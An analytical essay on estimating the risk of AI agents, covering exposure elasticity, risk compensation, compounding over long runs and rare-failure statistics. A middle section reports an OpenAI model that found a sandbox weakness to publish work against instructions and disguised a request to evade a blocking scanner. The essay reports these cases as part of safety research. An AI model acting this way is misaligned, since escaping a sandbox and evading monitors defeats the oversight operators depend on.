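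Approval may also be a weaker check than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid professionals by replacing one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The participants were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the result. Still, an exposure table should separate actions that a person approved from actions that a person examined. A company could estimate the difference by planting harmless fake prompts.

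Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, the proportion of projects that showed activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### The shift from reading to acting

Data from one provider can't show whether agents in general are gaining access. *How are AI agents used?* examines this question using the public tools that developers download for their agents. It sorts them into tools that read data, tools that reason about it and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of their downloads were of tools that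 can act. Agents are therefore gaining the power to act mostly through general-purpose tools, where nobody has limited in advance what they can change.

Total downloads grew even faster than the mix changed, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. But a download is an installation, and the study could not observe how often, if ever, an agent then called the tool. It had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 tool packages it examined, and it counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. The figures may mostly reflect developers trying out tools.

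To measure stakes, the study matched tools to occupations and used a US Department of Labor survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, but finance had more high-stakes action tools than the overall pattern predicted. The number of packages with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. An occupation's score can overstate the stakes of a particular tool, however. The medical tools in the study, for example, could process images but not authorize prescriptions.

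### An elasticity test

None of this growth shows that better behavior causes greater exposure. To test that claim, combine everything in the formula for expected harm except the rate into a single measure of exposure, *E* = *N* × *a* × *u* × *L*, so that expected harm is *H* = *r* × *E*. The elasticity of exposure, ε, is the percentage by which exposure grows when the rate falls by 1%:

$$\varepsilon = -\frac{d\ln E}{d\ln r} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad d\ln H = (1-\varepsilon)\,d\ln r$$

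If ε is 0, people don't respond to the better rate, and expected harm falls in proportion to the rate. Between 0 and 1, extra exposure offsets part of the improvement. At 1 it offsets all of it, and above 1 expected harm rises. Dividing the percentage growth in exposure by the percentage fall in the rate gives ε only for small changes. For larger ones, ε is the logarithm of the factor by which exposure grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the rate fell.

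Model B's rate is five times better than model A's and its exposure is twenty times greater, which gives an elasticity of ln 20 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.9. This figure would be the same if the company had just hired more people who use agents, so it doesn't show that the better rate caused the increase in exposure. Suppose exposure would have grown about 4.5-fold anyway, and the better rate caused a further 4.5-fold increase. The causal elasticity would then be about 0.93. On its own, the better rate would have reduced expected harm by about 11%, and the fourfold rise in total expected harm would be due to the growth that would have happened anyway.

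This distinction matters for deciding what to do next, though not for determining whether total risk has risen. If the causal elasticity is above 1, making the model better behaved increases total risk unless the company also limits exposure.

### What drivers do with safer cars

For decades, traffic researchers have studied a similar effect called *risk compensation*, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence that drivers took somewhat more risks after the United States began regulating car safety. He later explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that he had found the 1966 rules, which required seat belts and other devices, caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of driver deaths didn't change. Unchanged deaths would mean an elasticity of about 1. He now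 calls the work "primitive" and says his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect.

Later estimates were mostly smaller. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found offsetting behavior but had used aggregate data, which make it hard to tell whether the people who got safer cars were the ones who took more risks.

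Researchers in Munich avoided this problem by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning during hard braking so the driver can still steer. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they used accident records from 1981 to 1983 to test a strong version of the theory, in which drivers become careless enough to cancel the entire benefit. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

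*User responses to changes in traffic systems* (Evans, 1991) reports that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and that the total did not change. The added crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans judged that the brakes reduced harm, but by less than engineers would have expected. The elasticity was about 1 for the number of crashes and below 1 for harm. Someone testing agents could miss a similar difference if they counted incidents without weighting them by severity.

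Evans compared many such cases using the formula

$$\text{actual improvement} = (1+f) \times \text{expected improvement}$$

where *f* measures how people respond. For small changes, *f* is just −ε. He put seat-belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, so drivers hardly compensated at all and may even have become more careful. At the other extreme, a five-year study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks found that cars hit about twice as many pedestrians in the marked ones, relative to the number of people crossing. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

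People can compensate only for a change they notice. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speeds of passing cars on Ohio highways and used their license plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. The brakes made no significant difference to speed. In an earlier test-track experiment, drivers did go faster, but only if they had heard about the benefits and practiced hard braking. In a national survey, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had anti-lock brakes.

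### When compensation can exceed the improvement

Most of these studies concern how people drive, while much of the growth in AI exposure comes from people using agents more. Aviation may be a closer comparison. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, a formal analysis of when safer systems lead to more accidents, points out that almost nobody would fly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did. At first, making planes safer led to more crashes in total because people began to use them.

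In Trammell's model, an AI lab chooses *C*, which combines how capable its AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. Other people have already done an amount *S* of safety work. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$. If the lab avoids one, it gets a benefit of *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The lab maximizes

$$e^{-C/S}(C+k)$$

and the best choice, once *S* is greater than *k*, is *C* = *S* − *k*. The ratio *C*/*S* then equals 1 − *k*/*S*, which rises with *S* whenever *k* is positive. With *k* = 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 makes the lab triple *C* from 1 to 3, and the probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 61% to 47%. The safety work has backfired even though the lab is acting rationally.

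Suppose the lab has no use for a *C* above 1. Doubling *S* then can't lead it to raise *C* further, so the probability of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 61% to 78%. Compensation therefore depends on how much safety concerns are holding people back. Trammell thinks this explains why racing drivers compensate more than ordinary ones, since a little extra speed can win a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One from 1963 to 1973, found that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

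One reader objected that hardly anybody is holding back on AI now. Trammell agreed that safety concerns were not yet constraining developers much, but thought there was a good chance that this would change. How much these concerns limit exposure probably differs for each part of it. Cost and the supply of useful tasks may limit the number of actions more than fear does, while many companies would keep an agent away from payments or patient records because of what could go wrong. If so, a better safety record should increase access and stakes more than volume, and a company that tracks only the number of tool calls would miss that increase.

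*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, extends this reasoning with the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls. The argument works if safety measures only postpone a failure until the stakes are greater. If they prevent some failures altogether, as with model B's better rate, that benefit has to be weighed against the higher stakes of the failures that remain.

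### Whether trust or capability drives the growth

Some people do give models more autonomy when the models behave well. Anthropic's staff said they did so with Mythos Preview, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. Under such a policy, the elasticity is above zero by design, and whether it exceeds 1 depends on how much autonomy developers grant for each improvement.

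The introduction of auto mode in Claude Code allows a rough estimate. In this mode, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve every action. Anthropic made it the default on most plans after finding that it matched or outperformed manual review on every safety measure tested. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code).

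Here the falling rate is the rate of harmful actions that get past the check, and exposure is everything else that determines total risk. If pull requests are a fair proxy for exposure, it grew by 25% while the rate fell by 62%, an elasticity of about 0.2. Exposure would have had to grow by more than 160% to cancel the benefit. This estimate is fragile because adopters chose the new mode, flagged sessions are unusual, and a count of pull requests doesn't capture wider access or higher stakes. It also measures the response to a better safeguard, and people may respond differently to a better-behaved model.

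The main alternative explanation is that capability drives both trends. A more capable model finishes more of its tasks, so people give it more work and check it less. If the same training advances also make the model behave better, its rate of misbehavior will fall as exposure grows, even if nobody is reacting to the lower rate. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may have intervened less because they trusted the model more or because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

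Users would also struggle to detect an improvement like the one from model A to model B. Model B's rate of misaligned actions is only 20% lower per run, and someone who did 750 runs with either model would most likely see none. But they can easily tell which model writes better code, and would probably decide how much to trust each on that basis. Developers and large companies, however, see the results of millions of runs and can respond to small changes in the rate.

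The longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic took this as evidence that capability was not the only cause, but it counts equally against the idea that better alignment scores were responsible, because those also change with each release. Habit, more ambitious projects and improvements to the software fit a smooth trend better. The higher rate of auto-approval among experienced users also has several possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may just have learned how to change the setting, and those who distrusted the tool may have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

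Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching for trouble. If that is right, auto-approval rates overstate the loss of oversight, and *u*, the share of high-access misaligned actions that nothing stops in time, may not have risen.

The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help to continue alone. None of these categories is specific to preventing harm. The comparison is also per turn, so if experienced users' turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions, those users interrupt less often per action.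 Interrupting also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

Claude also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops limit its autonomy, but they depend on the model's own judgment, which is least reliable when the model is misaligned.

Other evidence suggests that supervision weakens with familiarity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial of a Volvo system that helps with steering and speed. Later in the trial, drivers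 were more likely to look at or handle something else when using the system than when driving manually.

The evidence suggests that exposure grows mainly because of capability and habit, and that safety records influence developers and big companies more than individual users. An elasticity above 1 is therefore possible but unproven. A company could measure its own by copying the Munich design. It would give randomly chosen teams the better-behaved model or safeguard, keep capability as similar as it could, and tell both groups what the safety tests had found. After a few months, it would fill in an exposure table for each group and compare the growth in unapproved, high-access and irreversible actions with the fall in the rate.

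## Adding up risk over a long run of actions

Part of model B's added exposure comes from its longer runs, because every extra action is another chance to do something the user would never have approved. Let *p* be the chance that any one action is misaligned. If the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance that all *n* actions in a run are acceptable is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one misaligned action is whatever is left:

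$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives 1 − *np* plus terms in *p*² and higher powers, which are negligible as long as *np* is well below 1. Model A's runs have 50 actions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misaligned, so about 0.05% of the runs should contain a misaligned action. Model B's runs have 200 actions, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance, so the figure is about 0.04%.

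Model B is therefore better per run as well as per action, but it has five times as many runs, so it still produces four times as many misaligned actions a year. A per-run score doesn't show this increase because it reflects the length of runs but not their number.

| Actions in one run | Model A: chance of at least one misaligned action | Model B: chance of at least one misaligned action | Model B: expected number (*np*) |
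|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 2 |

Model B does better on runs of equal length, but it loses that advantage once its runs are more than five times as long as model A's. On very long runs, *np* is still the expected number of misaligned actions, though it no longer approximates the chance of at least one. The expected number is *np* even if the actions aren't independent, because expected numbers add up however the actions are related. The chance of at least one misaligned action does depend on how they are related, but it can never exceed *np*.

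### Ord's half-life model

The same compounding underlies a well-known model of how AI agents fail at tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its chance of success then declines with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

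$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here *S* is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The length of task an agent can handle falls quickly as the required reliability rises. For 80% reliability, a task can be about a third as long as the half-life, for 90% about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. An agent with a half-life of a 40-hour week would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Ord suggested that this pattern arises because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

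The model uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time humans take. The agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

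In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

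The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, because METR's older task set had so few long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the human task times behind the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

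Time horizons on real work may be much shorter than METR's results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of those results with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. So a company can't infer its own agents' reliability from METR's chart.

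### Whether the failure rate is constant

If the rate were constant, horizons at 80% success would be about 3.1 times shorter than those at 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper by Kwa and colleagues that introduced METR's measure, found them four to six times shorter. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

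$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The scale λ sets how long a task the agent can manage, and the shape *k* describes how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. At *k* = 1 the rate is constant, above 1 it rises, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton estimated *k* at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. This would mean that both become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, and that the effect is stronger for humans.

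Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant hazard rate. Compared with the half-life model, a falling rate implies more success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones. But Hamilton's curve fits the data no better than METR's, and Ord points out that the two curves' estimates of the task length an agent can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short.

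The average failure rate can also fall without any task becoming safer, because runs on the riskier tasks tend to fail first. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure every hour and the other half carry a 50% risk. In the first hour, the average risk is 27.5%. By the fifth hour, most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the average risk is about 8%. METR's tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

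Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this ambiguity is general: measuring a curve of either kind, however precisely, can't rule out a failure rate that rises within every task. Ord had raised the possibility of such mixing in a footnote to the original paper.

Running the same task several times provides better evidence. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, and long tasks are no riskier per minute than short ones. Succeeding four times out of four at a one-hour task is then as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task with the same rate. The horizon for four successes should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one. In fits by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this means the risk of failing a task grows more than proportionally with its length, either because later steps are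 riskier or because long tasks are harder from the start.

Zhao then tested whether the same steps are harder inside a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. The first 24 steps were the same in the short and long versions. In one experiment, the model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap on chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the gap for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. These were not agent tasks, but they show that an error rate measured on short runs can be too low for the same steps in a long run.

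A minute of human time is also not a fixed unit of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty barely increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. A constant rate per minute is therefore at best a rough approximation, and the direction of its error is unsettled.

### Failing a task and taking a misaligned action

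These curves describe task failure, not misaligned actions. An agent can fail a task without doing anything misaligned, by giving up or writing code with a bug, and it may complete a task because it used a password it wasn't supposed to use. An agent that stops at every barrier will fail more tasks but misbehave less often.

Task failures and misaligned actions also accumulate differently. METR scores each run once, as a success or a failure, but a run can contain many misaligned actions. METR also measures task length by how long the task takes a human, which may have little to do with the number of actions an agent takes. It would therefore be a mistake to use a half-life from the time-horizon data to predict misbehavior.

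To learn how misbehavior varies over a run, a company would have to label misaligned actions in its logs by their position. Comparing the first hundred actions of all runs with the thousandth would mix the effect of position with the effect of harder work, because only the bigger jobs last that long. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, on tasks that share the same early steps. Checking whether each run is still free of misaligned actions at those checkpoints would separate the two effects.

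### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the best-documented case of misbehavior that emerged in long runs. It involved an internal model that was built to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

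In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for submissions on GitHub. After an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and used it to publish its work. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

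In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. An automatic scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model then disguised the request so the scanner wouldn't recognize it. It disclosed this openly in its comments to the user.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behavior, and the company paused internal access to the model. It built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it happens, whereas many existing controls approve or block one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

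OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no counts, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The replays covered failures the company already knew about, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing again. The monitor may also have missed some circumvention.

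Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and its candor but objected that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. In the formula for expected harm, the monitor lowers *u*, the share of high-access misaligned actions that nothing stops in time, and leaves the rate *r* mostly unchanged. For the current model, halving *u* reduces expected harm as much as halving *r*. Mowshowitz is concerned about later models, which may be better at evading the monitor. If so, *u* will rise again, and a high rate of attempts will matter much more.

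### How actions in a run depend on one another

The compounding formula assumes that actions are independent and carry the same risk. A persistent agent violates this assumption, because a blocked attempt makes another attempt more likely. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of getting past a barrier. An agent that gives up after one try gets past it 2% of the time, one that makes five tries about 10%, and one that makes a hundred about 87%. These figures assume that the tries are independent, and an agent that learns from each failure would do better. A safeguard that holds up in short runs can therefore fail in long ones, and OpenAI would not have seen the model break out if it had stopped its evaluation after half an hour.

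The odds can also drift over a run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so a rule from the first message may have less influence on the thousandth action. When the chance differs from action to action, the expected number of misaligned actions is the sum of the individual chances:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Suppose model B's rate of misaligned actions rose in proportion to an action's position in the run and still averaged 1 in 500,000 over the first 200 actions. A run of 2,000 actions would then have an expected 0.04 misaligned actions, compared with 0.004 at a constant rate.

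In that case, average run length is no longer enough to estimate risk. If 99% of runs had 100 actions and 1% had 10,100, the average would still be 200, but the expected number of misaligned actions would be about 26 times as high as if every run had 200. A company that suspects drift should look at its longest runs first.

Some harmful sequences contain no action that a per-action test would judge misaligned. Reading a configuration file, writing a short script and connecting to a server are all routine, but together they may move private data somewhere it shouldn't go. If a checker approves each step separately, every *p* in the sum is zero and so is the total. OpenAI concluded from its case of the disguised request that a monitor also has to check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading toward.

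Dependence between actions can also reduce harm. An agent that notices it has changed the wrong file can restore it, which limits the loss, though the original action still counts toward the rate. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which repeated unsuccessful actions. But working around a failed command takes much the same skill as getting around a security check, so a more adaptable model may fail at tasks less often while taking misaligned actions more often.

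Finally, misaligned actions may cluster in a few runs. An agent that starts working around a restriction may take ten misaligned steps in a row, while thousands of other runs contain none. The table shows how this clustering would affect model B's 5 million runs a year.

| Misaligned actions in each affected run | Expected misaligned actions per year | Runs affected per year | Share of runs affected |
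|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 200 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.0004% |

Clustering leaves the expected number of misaligned actions unchanged but reduces the number of runs that contain any. For the same 2,000 actions, a per-run score would look ten times better in the second row than in the first. Whether expected harm stays the same depends on what the actions do. Ten separate deletions destroy about ten times as much as one, but ten attempts to open the same locked door do no more damage than the one that works. A burst gives a monitor more opportunities to detect the problem, but if the monitor misses it, the harm happens all at once.

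Misbehavior probably clusters to some extent. In the study of coding sessions, one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, and OpenAI's model tried again after the scanner blocked it. A company that reports a per-run rate should therefore also publish the average number of misaligned actions per affected run.

### Measuring repeated attempts

People who rely on an agent for the same job every day need to know whether it will succeed every time. The measure $\text{pass}^k$ is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts. For a single task with success rate *s* and independent attempts, it equals $s^k$, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts.

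The result also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest still averages 80%, and its score for four successes out of four is also 80%. Real agents fall between this extreme and fully independent failures. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

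Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency across repeated runs more directly. To score *outcome consistency*, they take the share *s* of a task's runs that succeeded, calculate $(2s-1)^2$, and average over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It also contributes 1 if the agent always fails, so an agent can be predictable enough to score high while failing most tasks.

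Two other measures compare repeated runs of a task. *Trajectory consistency* is higher when the runs use a similar mix of actions in a similar order, and *resource consistency* is higher when their cost, time and number of calls vary less. When most runs look alike, anyone monitoring whole runs can more easily spot an unusual sequence or an unexpectedly long run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They keep safety violations out of the overall score because averaging them with other measures would hide rare disasters.

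Outcome consistency is too coarse to measure rare misbehavior well. If a run succeeds whenever it contains no misaligned action, and every task carries the same risk, model A scores 0.9980 and model B scores 0.9984. Almost nobody would notice this difference, or guess from it that one deployment will produce four times as many misaligned actions as the other.

The all-*k* measure works better, as long as *k* matches the number of runs people actually do. If runs are independent, a team that does 1,000 runs a year has a 61% chance of a year without a misaligned action with model A, and a 67% chance with model B. But if the team does five times as many runs with model B, as the whole company did, that chance falls to 14%.

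## Estimating the rate of rare failures

The figures for models A and B depend on knowing how often each model takes a misaligned action. A company usually has to estimate this rate from tests, and a well-behaved model may pass every one. That result makes high rates implausible, because a model with a high rate would probably have failed at least once, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

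If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, as it was for a run of *n* actions. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5% and take logarithms, using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003% in OpenAI's models has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

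Showing that model B's rate is below 1 in 500,000 therefore takes 1.5 million clean actions. If actions within a run depend on one another, the run is the independent unit, and the company needs 7,500 clean runs of 200 actions each. Those runs show that fewer than 0.04% of runs contain a misaligned action. That limit is equivalent to a rate below 1 in 500,000 actions only if each affected run contains one misaligned action. If misaligned actions come in bursts of ten, the rate could be as high as 1 in 50,000 despite the same clean result.

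A model that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. If model B's true rate is 1 in 500,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 1.5 million actions without a failure. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.2 million. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is less likely to reject a good model, but testers need to fix its length in advance rather than stop when the result looks favorable.

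| Failures allowed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Actions needed to show a rate below 1 in 500,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.5 million | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 2.4 million | 31% |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 3.9 million | 46% |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 8.5 million | 77% |

The bound is less reassuring when the deployment is much larger than the test. After 10,000 test runs without a failure, up to 0.03% of runs could still fail, which would mean 3,000 failures in 10 million real runs. The test also can't show that any failures will occur. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a lower bound of zero when testers see no failures. A company deciding whether to give an agent its customers' data would have to plan for a wide range, from zero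 to 3,000 failures.

### Clean results on part of the problem

A clean result also covers only the kinds of failure that graders look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the chance that a session contains a kind of failure that hasn't appeared in testing. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions, since many one-off failures suggest that more kinds remain. If 3,000 sessions turn up six kinds of failure seen only once, about 0.2% of future sessions should contain a new kind.

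The paper's bound stays valid however often testers check it, so they can keep testing until the bound is low enough. The paper tests the method on 4,961 real coding sessions with a fixed list of failure types. Each of 1,000 simulated evaluations draws 3,000 of these sessions at random. Because the whole population is known, the bound can be compared with the true chance of an unseen failure type.

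An agent may be so unlikely to complete a dangerous task with many steps that testers instead start the agent at several milestones and see whether it gets past each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a clean record proves depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

Suppose the task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, we can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, we can conclude this for only ten attempts.

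The results differ because the risk grows faster when an agent keeps its progress between attempts. If it has to restart after each failure, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles its small chance of finishing. If it keeps its progress, doubling the attempts doubles its chance of passing each of four milestones, so its chance of finishing grows about sixteenfold. Agents that save files and notes between attempts are closer to the second case. Both results also assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test doesn't measure this.

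### What testing alone can't establish

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, whose required failure rate can be as low as one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. The paper also rejects the shortcut of combining several separately written programs, because the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, which nobody could test either.

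Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no useful prior knowledge should believe after watching a system run without failing. The answer is that it has about an even chance of running for as long again. More generally, after *n* clean runs the chance that the next *m* are also clean is about

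$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

If every failure rate between 0 and 1 is assumed to be equally likely before testing, then after 10,000 clean test runs, the chance of getting through 10 million real ones without a failure is about 0.1%. That assumption is too pessimistic for a carefully built system, but the result shows how little assurance a clean test provides by itself when the deployment is a thousand times larger.

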